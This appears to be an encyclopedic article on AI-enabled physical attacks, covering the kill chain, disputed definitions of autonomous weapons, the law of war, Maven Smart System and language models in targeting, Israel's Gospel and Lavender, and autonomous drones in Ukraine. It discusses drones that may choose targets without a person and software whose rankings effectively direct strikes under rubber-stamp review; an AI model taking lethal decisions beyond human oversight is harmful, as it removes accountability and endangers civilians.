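# Physical attacks enabled or directed by AI: their forms, their failures and who is in command

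## What an AI-enabled attack is, and the steps from finding a target to striking it

An AI-enabled attack is a physical attack in which artificial intelligence does some of the work that soldiers, analysts or saboteurs would otherwise do. Software may search drone video for a hidden vehicle, steer a missile over its last kilometre, or help an intruder take over the controls of a water plant. In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States used AI tools for intelligence, targeting and damage assessment, while US Central Command stressed that people made the final targeting decisions.

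All of these are kinetic attacks, meaning attacks that cause physical damage, injury or death. Soldiers mostly use the word for bombs, shells and missiles, but here it also covers a cyberattack that makes a generator shake itself apart. Stealing data or jamming a radio counts only if something breaks or someone gets hurt as a result.

### The kill chain

Militaries divide an attack into a sequence of steps called the kill chain: find, identify, track, decide, strike and assess. The labels differ a little between armed forces. For example, an army would follow these steps to hunt a truck-mounted rocket launcher that fires and then hides.

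The launcher is hard to find because satellites, drones, radars and radio intercepts produce far more material than analysts can look through. Automatic target recognition, software that labels objects in sensor data as possible targets, can search hours of video and flag every shape that resembles a launcher. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. It can answer questions, write plans and operate software, and it can pull every mention of the launcher out of thousands of reports. People decide where the sensors point and what the software searches for.

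The next step is to identify the flagged shape, which could be a launcher, a decoy or a fire engine. The software gives it a label and usually a score for how well it matches. Software with no category for fire engines may label one as the closest category it has, so an analyst checks the label against independent evidence, such as a second image or a report from the ground, and confirms or rejects it.

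The truck then drives off. Tracking software joins sightings from different sensors into one path. When trees or a bridge hide the truck, the software predicts where it will come out. At this step, the human operator mostly checks that the path hasn't jumped to a different truck, and sends another drone when the first one loses sight of the road.

At the decision step, a commander, often with a legal adviser, decides whether to attack, when, and with what weapons. AI can rank the candidate targets, match them to available aircraft and munitions, estimate the blast damage to nearby houses and draft the order. The commander weighs the value of destroying the launcher against the harm the strike may do to people nearby, then approves or refuses the attack.

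In the next step, the strike, a person releases the weapon. Terminal guidance, the onboard steering of a drone or missile during its final approach, may then take over. A drone with such guidance can stay on course to the truck even after jamming cuts the radio link. The operator may be able to call the drone off while the link lasts, but not after it is lost, unless the designers built in another way to abort.

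Assessment is the last step. Software compares images from before and after the strike and estimates whether the launcher still works. People judge whether the attack achieved anything, whether it hurt anyone it should not have, and whether to strike again, which would restart the sequence. Some products, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, span several of these steps, so a reader learns little from a headline about an "AI strike" without knowing which step the software handled.

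### Informing, carrying out, directing

AI informs an attack when it supplies information or proposals to people who then decide. Such software is usually called a decision-support system. AI carries out part of an attack when it performs a step itself, such as the final approach to the truck. It directs an attack when its output determines what to hit or when, and the people or machines responsible for later steps act on that output without making the choice again themselves.

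One operation can combine all of these roles, because each role belongs to a step rather than to the whole operation. In the launcher hunt, a recognition program informs the analyst, a second program might assign three drones to three trucks and set the order of attack, and each drone then flies its own last stretch. Networks make the roles harder to separate. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the legal scholar Aurel Sari (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), describes linked sensors, "deciders" and weapons in which the part that spots a target, the part that validates it and the part that fires can change with the circumstances. It may therefore be impossible to know in advance which machine will do what.

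In sabotage through computers, too, the AI's role depends on how much the attacker hands over to it. An AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little human input at each step, could map a power company's network for a human intruder, operate the intruder's tools, or choose which plant to damage.

The boundary between informing an attack and directing it is weak. Software that formally only advises a commander is in effect directing the attack if the commander approves hundreds of its proposals in a shift, with seconds for each. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, gives the software still more control. Because its role depends partly on what the people around it do, inspecting the software alone will not show whether it informs or directs.

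### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers use a second set of terms, which describe the human's role. With a human "in the loop", a weapon engages only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon needs no further human action after someone switches it on.

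These phrases are useful but somewhat misleading, because they describe a person's place in the process but not how much that person can see or how long they have. A sailor supervising an automatic gun against an incoming missile is on the loop for only seconds. A person's role can also change from one step to the next. The operator who picked the truck is in the loop for that choice, but out of it once jamming cuts the link and the drone flies on alone.

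### What counts as an autonomous weapon

*So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, an article on the US Air Force's Air University site, traces the most common definition of an autonomous weapon to Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defined it as a weapon that, when activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The department revised the directive in 2023, and Sari (2026) points out in a University of Exeter working paper that the revised text defines an operator as a person, so the intervention it refers to is still human. The directive separately requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

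The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon almost as the Pentagon does, as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The two definitions give the same result for the machines that most people picture. The Pentagon's focuses on what the operator still has to do after activating the weapon, while the ICRC's focuses on what triggers it, namely sensor data that match a stored "target profile", so the user may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) reflects that concern throughout and proposes a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a description that would also fit a landmine quite well. The Pentagon's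 directive excludes mines and cyber capabilities. It is an internal policy for deciding which weapons need extra review by senior officials, whereas the ICRC is arguing for a treaty.

Governments have tried to agree on common terms in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In 2025, ASIL Insights (2025), a publication of the American Society of International Law, still found no consensus definition in international law. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted one, which it calls a "characterization", by consensus or near-consensus. In the wording that EJIL: Talk! reproduces, a lethal autonomous weapon system is a set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that, without a human operator stepping in, "is capable of" identifying a target, selecting it, and engaging it "in a way that results in loss of life".

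Nearly every part of that sentence is disputed, including the list of tasks. The American definition names two, selecting and engaging, while the group's definition names three. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 2*, a civil-society record of the 2025 talks, describes some delegations arguing that a system must perform all of the tasks autonomously to qualify, and others replying that this test would exclude a whole range of relevant systems. Under the all-tasks test, a system would not be an autonomous weapon if a person confirmed the target's identity and the machine did everything else.

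The word "lethal" caused a similar problem. Norway objected that focusing on weapons designed to kill people would limit the subject to anti-personnel systems. The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), addressed this in a secondary clause, which said that a system was not excluded merely because someone could use it only to destroy objects or cause injury. The adopted version puts loss of life in the main sentence. The group's Chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, tried to limit the effect by recording an understanding before adoption. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that "is capable of" governs everything after it, and that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function counts. On that reading, the definition covers a gun that can kill, even if its owner bought it to shoot down missiles.

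Negotiators also dropped the requirement that the components be "functionally integrated". Sari's example in the EJIL: Talk! post is a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station clearly fell outside the old definition. Under the new wording, "operating together", that is less certain, as it is for much of the software in a modern targeting network. The Chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts it, and the plain wording supports that doubt. The change matters in practice because states may have to give components of a weapon the legal review that they owe to new weapons.

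States struggle to agree on a one-sentence definition mostly because it decides which weapons any later limit would cover, so governments that disagree about limits also disagree about the definition. According to the transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, while Austria wanted negotiations on a protocol. Türkiye accepted the characterization only as a description, open to later change. The conference ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. States now share a non-binding characterization that they interpret differently.

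The four examples in the table illustrate these distinctions. The last column is an interpretation, because no court or treaty body has applied the September text.

| Example | What the AI does | Where the person is | Autonomous weapon under the US directive? | Under the September 2026 UN text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-proposal system | Informs: finds and ranks possible targets | In the loop, approving targets | No, it is not a weapon | Probably not alone; arguable if it feeds an autonomous weapon |
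| Drone with terminal guidance | Carries out the final approach | In the loop for the choice of target, then on or out of it | No if a person chose the target; yes if the drone chooses | Same dividing line, on the Chair's reading |
| Automatic ship defence gun | Carries out detection, selection and firing | On the loop, able to stop it | Yes, of the supervised kind | Probably yes, since it can also fire on crewed aircraft |
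| Cyberattack on a power plant | Any role, depending on what the attacker hands over | In, on or out of the loop | No, the directive excludes cyber capabilities | Unclear: is the code a weapon, and can it kill? |

The answer for target-proposal software matters because armies now use such software widely. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, judged that the group's earlier draft would not cover decision-support systems. Software can therefore shape thousands of strikes and remain outside the debate on autonomous weapons, as long as a person approves each strike.

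A drone's category depends on who chose its target. The Chair's recorded understanding distinguishes a particular formation that the attacking personnel have picked out themselves from a class of targets, such as "tanks in this valley", within which the system decides what to hit. A drone that follows the truck its operator marked falls into the first category. The same airframe falls into the second if it runs different software and is sent to find any truck that fits the target class. An observer on the ground could not tell the two drones apart.

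Autonomy in weapons is older than modern AI. Navies have used radar-guided ship guns like this one since the 1970s. Operators set the firing criteria in advance because a missile arrives too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war (also called international humanitarian law) applies to the use of any weapon in armed conflict, whatever the weapon is called. Three of its rules govern the choice and conduct of an attack. The duty to follow them falls on states, the parties to a conflict and individual people, and "not on machines", as the experts' 2025 draft puts it, so a commander cannot pass that duty to a program.

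The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the military ones. Software can recognise a tank reasonably well in good conditions. But legal status often depends on conduct, which a camera may not capture. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians. The bus looks the same throughout, but an attack that was lawful while it carried soldiers may be unlawful afterwards. Wounded or surrendering soldiers pose the same difficulty, since the law protects them too.

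Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the attacker should expect harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule does not require equal casualties on each side, and compliance depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, not on what happens later. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the military value of destroying a missile launcher at a given time depends on the rest of the campaign, and there is no agreed unit for weighing that value against lives.

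Precautions are the practical duties around those judgements. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. The duty to cancel is hard to meet with a weapon that nobody can recall in flight. The experts' 2025 draft responds with limits that people set during planning on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements.

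These rules belong to armed conflict. A lone attacker who sabotages a water plant in peacetime is a matter for criminal law.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

An attack can also widen a conflict, whether or not the people who ordered it wanted that. Escalation is deliberate when a government takes a step that it expects to enlarge or intensify the fighting. In February 1917, for example, Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare knowing that this would probably bring the United States into the war, and gambled that it could defeat Britain first.

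Inadvertent escalation also begins with an intended act, but one side crosses a line that it did not know mattered to the other. In October 1950 American-led forces deliberately advanced into North Korea and towards the Chinese border. Washington had taken China's warnings for bluff and did not intend to start a war with China, but within weeks the American-led forces were fighting one.

Escalation is accidental when it results from something nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or a mistake. On the night of 24 August 1940, German bombers, apparently lost, dropped bombs on central London, which Hitler had placed off limits. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and within a fortnight London was the main target of the German air campaign. The threat of retaliation may deter a government from escalating deliberately, but it does not prevent mistakes like this one.

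## Software that finds and proposes targets

The US military's Maven Smart System is the best-documented software of this kind. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones and satellites recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Some drones filmed around the clock over Iraq and Afghanistan, and nobody ever looked at the footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that an executive at the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

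Google supplied early technology for Project Maven and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over. "Maven" is the whole programme, which also produces recognition models, and the Maven Smart System is the platform on which people see the results and act on them. About 50,000 people used the platform in January 2026. A Pentagon official told a conference that the number had passed 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

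### One target in Maven

Suppose a drone films the truck-mounted launcher from the kill-chain example. The video enters Maven together with satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and written reports. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected its version to 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since. Much of the system's value comes from the tedious work of making data formats compatible. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting the data and about 3 percent analysing it.

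Automatic target recognition then draws a yellow box around the launcher, for an analyst to confirm or reject.

The launcher also appears on a map with the system's other data on the area, including the positions of friendly forces and civilians. Analysts used to compare the output of several unconnected systems, sometimes on paper printouts from terminals in different places. A shared map makes contradictions easier to notice, but it can only show what is in the databases. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that out-of-date American intelligence maps apparently still showed a school in the Iranian town of Minab as part of a military base.

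Once the user selects the launcher, an algorithm lists the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it and ranks them by criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel. This ranking only helps the user decide how to strike. Other tools can inform the decision whether to strike at all. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, lists collateral damage estimates among the AI-enabled functions in the American system.

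A person then approves the strike and can order it from the same screen. Central Command's assurance that people made the final decisions in Iran does not cover how closely they examined the proposed strikes. RUSI found the degree of human oversight of the AI-enabled functions in Iran "unclear".

According to Klare, the system can review damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes. A wrong report could therefore lead to a second strike on a wrecked truck, or take a working launcher off the list.

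### What language models added

Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. They can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the recognition software. An analyst might ask in plain English where launchers tend to reappear after firing, and get an answer that would otherwise take days of scrolling through old detections.

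An anonymous official at the same agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the figure without explaining how the official measured it. Some of the gains come from faster paperwork. For example, one Maven tool searches the rules on which intelligence the United States may share with allies, a notoriously slow process.

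Claude, Anthropic's language model, did this work in Maven from late 2024. Commanders could use it to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, and rank them by strategic importance. Reports differ on whether this amounts to choosing targets. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. A source in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* said that the model was a layer on top of existing software and was not connected to any weapon.

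These accounts differ less than they seem to. A model that sorts records from other systems adds no new targets, but the order of its list can affect what gets bombed first. If planners simply work down that list, the model directs much of the campaign even though it controls no weapons.

The Pentagon removed Claude from Maven and other classified systems during 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. In March a colonel told Janes, the defence publisher, that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven. In June the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, stated under oath that Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, was already in use in Maven. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, as saying in September that all the Maven work had moved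 off Claude "months ago". Other classified systems took longer. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story carried by Prensa Libre, reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

Several models replaced Claude. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. People who build applications on the system choose the model themselves, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). None of these officials and executives said Claude was still in use in Maven alongside the new models.

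Sankar, who sells Maven, said the change had no operational impact. Michael, whose department buys it, said its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok "way faster". Neither said how often each model leaves out a fact or misranks a target, which matters more here than how quickly it replies.

### How fast the system is

During Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people used Maven to match the performance of the American cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in US history. This comparison is the most quoted measure of Maven's speed, and both CSIS and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cite it.

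A hundredfold saving in staff is striking even after allowing for twenty years of better computers and communications. But it comes from an exercise, where the enemy does not seriously try to hide, jam or deceive, and no real civilians live next to the target. The comparison is usually quoted without an error rate for either cell, although exercises are a good place to measure accuracy because the organisers know what every object is.

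In the war itself, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. Other figures for the campaign are hard to fit together:

- In a television interview reported in Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, Sankar spoke of 2,000 strikes in 48 hours.
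- Stanley's sworn statement gives 2,000 targets in 96 hours, half that rate.
- The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, a third of the rate on the first day.

The first two figures may cover different periods or count different things, since several strikes can hit one target. Reports also differ on which software the sworn statement credits. *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report on Space War, credits Maven with enabling the 2,000 strikes, while *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) credits Grok. Maven is more plausible, because CSIS wrote after the war had begun that Claude had until then been the model behind Maven's language tools. The government also filed the statement in a lawsuit over the power supply of an xAI data centre, so it had a reason to stress Grok's importance.

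Sankar's claims about planning time are even looser. In October he said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is a thousandfold reduction in working hours. In Fox News' *America is 'humiliating' adversaries with advanced military tech*, he compared one person working for two weeks with 50 people working for six months in the 2003 war, a reduction of about 650-fold. He may have been describing different tasks. Without a definition of the task or a record of the work, neither ratio can be treated as a measurement.

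All of these numbers measure output. A strike counts the same whether it hits a launcher, a decoy or a family's house, and whether or not destroying the target made any difference to the war. The White House said that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, but The New York Times and others reported the destruction of civilian facilities. Pentagon officials nevertheless present the count itself as the achievement. At the September conference that Harper covered, Stanley cited the 13,000 targets as an example of "using AI at scale."

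Another reason the first-day figure is a poor test of target-finding is that many of the targets were old. Militaries distinguish targets they discover during the fighting from deliberate targets, which they select in advance. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders say that Central Command keeps a list of deliberate targets compiled over decades. They say that military lawyers scrutinise the list and that human reviewers look at the targets again in the last day or two before a strike. According to Washington Post reporting summarised in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, officials had been developing targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war.

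With such a list, a headquarters can find 1,000 targets in a day without software. It still has to match them to aircraft and missiles, put the attacks in order and keep the planes out of each other's way. Maven helps with that too, so it may well account for much of the pace. Semafor's sources say the military's AI is mostly meant for unknown or moving targets. Those would make up more of the list later in a campaign, after the fixed sites are gone. Nobody has published how many of the 13,000 came from the old list and how many from wartime analysts or software.

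### Gospel and Lavender

Israel developed its software in response to a different shortage. The Israeli Air Force ran out of targets in the 2014 Gaza war, and in 2019 the military set up a targets division of several hundred officers and soldiers to produce more. The division uses a program called Habsora, or the Gospel. The program searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that may belong to an armed group and recommends them to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on for attack.

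According to the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, Lavender gives people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Both programs look for resemblance to known cases, but Lavender's output is harder to check. A building stays in place, so an analyst can ask for a new photograph of it, whereas membership of an armed group has to be inferred from a person's contacts and habits. The attacker also has to decide where to strike the person, which largely determines who else dies.

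A system of this kind depends on the examples it learns from. A review of Israel's May 2021 war in Gaza by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington group sympathetic to Israel, found that analysts had thrown away their material on sites they examined and decided were not targets. The Gospel therefore had plenty of data on targets but little on sites that merely resemble them, which gave it a poor basis for telling a weapons store from an ordinary warehouse.

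Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that analysts used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that in the 2021 war the targets division produced 100 a day with its new software. He said the military attacked half of them. By another count, only about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in that war came from the Gospel, or about 18 a day over eleven days of fighting. Kohavi was probably counting the output of the whole division, including the work of its staff, though his figure is often cited as the speed of the program alone.

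In the war that began in October 2023 the numbers were much larger. The military said in early November that the division had identified more than 12,000 targets. By December the military had struck over 22,000, at up to 250 a day. The American broadcaster NPR noted that it was unclear how many of these came from the Gospel. Another program, Fire Factory, calculates munition loads, assigns targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. A Bloomberg report from before the war said the program cut this work from hours to minutes.

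The figures for Lavender come from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call, and whose testimony The Guardian also published. They said that the program at one point listed as many as 37,000 men, and that the military approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding it right in 90 percent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 men were listed wrongly. One officer said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human". Officers also said that the military preferred to attack low-ranking men at home, and that it often used unguided bombs to avoid wasting expensive ones on them.

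The Israeli military called some of these claims baseless and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It said the tool the officers described is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers may attack. Under its directives, analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definitions.

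Part of this disagreement is about words, since a table that combines intelligence on each person and a table that ranks people for attack could hold much the same data. The part about conduct is more serious. Both accounts could be true, because the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did under pressure for more targets. Six people's accounts cannot establish how common the 20-second check was, and neither can a directive, which people may not have followed. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how often they rejected one, would settle the matter.

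### Better strikes or more of them

Supporters of these systems argue that they make attacks more precise. Tired people miss things, and Project Maven was originally meant to help soldiers who watched drone footage for up to 16 hours a day, according to a talk by Stanley quoted in the technology publication Pirate Wires. If software does the searching and copying, analysts can spend their time on the doubtful cases. The commander sees friendly forces and nearby civilians on the same map as the target, and gets an estimate of the likely damage sooner.

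CSET argues that decision-support software could make military planning faster, with fewer people, while keeping quality and human judgement. The American process for planning each day's air sorties, for example, runs on a 72-hour timeline that is decades old. A shorter cycle could also protect civilians, because a picture taken this morning is a better guide to who is in a building than one taken three days ago.

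The opposing argument is that the same time savings let commanders strike targets they would once have left alone. Preparing a target used to take scarce expert time, so commanders had to reserve it for targets that justified the work. Software removes that limit when it can produce another target with almost no expert time. There is some evidence of this in Gaza. An official who had worked on targeting in earlier operations there told The Guardian that the military had not previously bombed the homes of junior Hamas members. The official believed that it now hit the homes of suspected operatives of any rank.

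Software alone does not explain that change. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel's leaders made a political decision to wage a far more destructive campaign, and they might have done so with target lists drawn up by hand. But without the software, they could hardly have examined tens of thousands of junior suspects.

Faster software may also leave people less time to deliberate, although it was supposed to give them more. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British policy institute, who worries that approval could become "a mere formality". RUSI raises the related problem that machines have become faster while human deliberation has not, so the software may end up setting the pace at which people decide.

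Both sides can be right, because one is talking about harm per strike and the other about total harm. Suppose an air force kills an average of one civilian per strike over 100 strikes. If software halves that rate and commanders respond by striking ten times as often, 500 civilians die instead of 100. The heavier campaign might still save lives overall if it ends the war sooner, but that is a claim about strategy, and the software's accuracy does little to support it.

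To decide between the two cases, researchers would need a record of whether the proposal for each strike came from an old list, an analyst or a program. They would also need to know how many proposals reviewers rejected, how long reviews took and what evidence reviewers looked at. A low rejection rate could reflect either excellent proposals or careless reviewers. An independent team could tell these apart by investigating a random sample of approved targets, ideally on the ground, and comparing its findings with the original labels. Staff records would show whether analysts used the time they saved to check targets more carefully or to process more of them.

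The hardest part is estimating what would have happened without the software. The closest measure would compare civilian deaths, per strike and in total, with those in a similar campaign fought without it, but other things change between wars. RUSI notes that the United States had gutted its system for reducing civilian harm before the Iran campaign, so anyone comparing deaths before and after could blame the software for harm caused by the cuts. Comparing units within one war that adopted the software at different times would partly avoid this problem. Maven handles a target from first detection to damage report on a single platform, so the Pentagon could probably get much of the information from Maven's logs. It would still have to send people, or rely on those already there, to find out who was in the buildings.

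## Drones and missiles that select or follow targets themselves

Maven and the Gospel run in headquarters, and others carry out the strikes. Other software runs on the weapon and does part of a pilot's work, such as navigating, spotting a vehicle or steering the final dive. Most drones with this software follow a target that a person picked. A few reports published in 2026 describe drones that also picked the target, though the decisions people made before launch differed greatly from case to case.

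### Four functions that do not come as a set

News stories call a drone an "AI drone" if it has any of four functions. The oldest is navigation without satellite signals. Most drones find their position from GPS or a similar system, whose faint signals are easy to jam. A drone with a camera can instead compare the roads, rivers and hills below it with stored satellite images. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, notes that American Tomahawk missiles matched images this way in the 1980s. In the hunt for the truck-mounted launcher, a missile with only this function could hit the launcher's last known position precisely, but it would miss the launcher if the truck had left an hour earlier.

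Recognising a type of object is a different problem, which requires software trained on many examples and a clear enough picture. A drone programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* says detection quickly becomes unreliable when the target is only a few pixels across. Recognition software also doesn't steer the drone, so a reconnaissance drone can label launchers without being able to hit them.

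The software can follow a target without identifying it. An operator marks something on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at that patch of the image, whether it shows a launcher or a haystack. It may lose the target when the target passes behind a tree or the background looks similar to it. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a survey by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved into a pile of debris at the last minute.

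The last of the four functions, choosing among targets, can be the simplest, because a rule such as "attack the nearest one" is enough. It doesn't require a camera. Israel's Harpy, a drone in service since the 1990s, finds radars by their transmissions and attacks them. Like the automatic ship guns of the 1970s, it can work without modern AI because its targets are easy to detect.

Ukrainian companies develop these functions as separate software modules that fit many different drones, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. They train small models on small datasets, since a cheap drone can carry only a small computer. A more powerful computer weighs more and drains the battery faster, so the drone carries less explosive or has a shorter range. Combining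 the functions is also hard. The head of Vermeer, a company whose drones navigate by terrain images, told Euromaidan Press that 35 other pieces had to work besides image matching.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies using live video from the drone's camera. A jammer fills the radio frequencies with noise, so the pilot loses the picture, the controls or both. The drone then fails unless it can continue without the pilot. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) quotes Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with an FPV team for six months from late 2024. He found standard models "highly susceptible" to jamming and came home "a bit disillusioned".

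How much a drone has to do alone depends on where the jamming starts. If the jammer protects only the target, the pilot can fly most of the way, mark the launcher and leave the last few hundred metres to terminal guidance. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. The pilot has to mark the target before the link breaks, so the camera must be able to make it out from outside the jammed area. One Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. CSIS reports that recognition software has an average range of one kilometre in combat and up to two in optimal conditions. The two accounts may describe different cameras.

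Jamming along the whole front line is harder to deal with than jamming only near targets. The head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in the summer of 2024 that Russia had placed its jammers along the line, so crews struggled to keep contact with their drones from launch. A drone that loses contact this early must also navigate for itself. If the target can drive away during the flight, the drone must recognise and choose a target when it arrives. As the jammed area grows, the drone has to take over more of the pilot's tasks, and choosing the target is the last of these.

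Armies can also counter jamming without letting drones guide themselves. Both sides turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which gives a jammer no radio link to attack and lets the pilot see and steer until impact. The Institute for the Study of War describes this as a shift away from machine vision, which had disappointed both sides in 2024 and early 2025. The cable limits the drone's range and may snag, so it suits attacks on the front line better than attacks on a road 150 kilometres behind it.

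Armies have reasons besides jamming to want more autonomy. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and one operator could run several strikes at once if the drones flew themselves. Crews could also launch from farther away, which matters because Rubicon, a Russian drone organisation, has made killing Ukrainian drone pilots a priority. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, which would also appeal to armed groups.

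### From doubts in 2025 to wide use in 2026

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. A manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used at the front. The drones had trouble homing in on moving targets. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about one for every 200 of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

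By July 2026, Axe was describing terminal guidance as widespread. It reached short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones in 2026. Middle-strike drones fly well past the front line, and from spring 2026 they repeatedly hit Russian supply convoys in a zone about 240 kilometres deep. The manufacturer who was unimpressed with terminal guidance in 2025 had said that it already normally worked for fixed-wing drones on longer flights. Axe says Ukraine makes millions of FPV drones and tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year, but these totals include drones without the software.

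This makes only part of the 2025 judgement on terminal guidance out of date. The Institute for the Study of War counted a drone as fully AI-enabled only if it could tell targets apart without human help, and classed locking onto a marked target as a lesser capability. In August 2026, Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, said that both sides had still used machine vision at scale only in the final stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target.

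The middle-strike drones may already be an exception. Ukraine's defence ministry describes how they are used in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. Before launch, software plans a route around known air defences and jammers. An operator flies the drone to a designated square on the map, up to 200 kilometres behind the front, and then the onboard software takes over. It works out the drone's position from the terrain, looks for military equipment, puts a tracking marker on a valid target when it recognises one, and steers the dive.

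The ministry's description leaves unclear whether the operator or the drone chooses the truck. If the operator confirms the marker, this is ordinary terminal guidance; if not, the drone is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. CSIS found in early 2025 that people still made the engagement decisions and could override the software, but an override needs a radio link, which jamming may have cut.

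Official policy doesn't settle the matter either. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) states that Ukraine officially fields no systems that select and engage targets without a person. It adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of target interception, which seems to conflict with the ministry's advertisement of AI for that stage.

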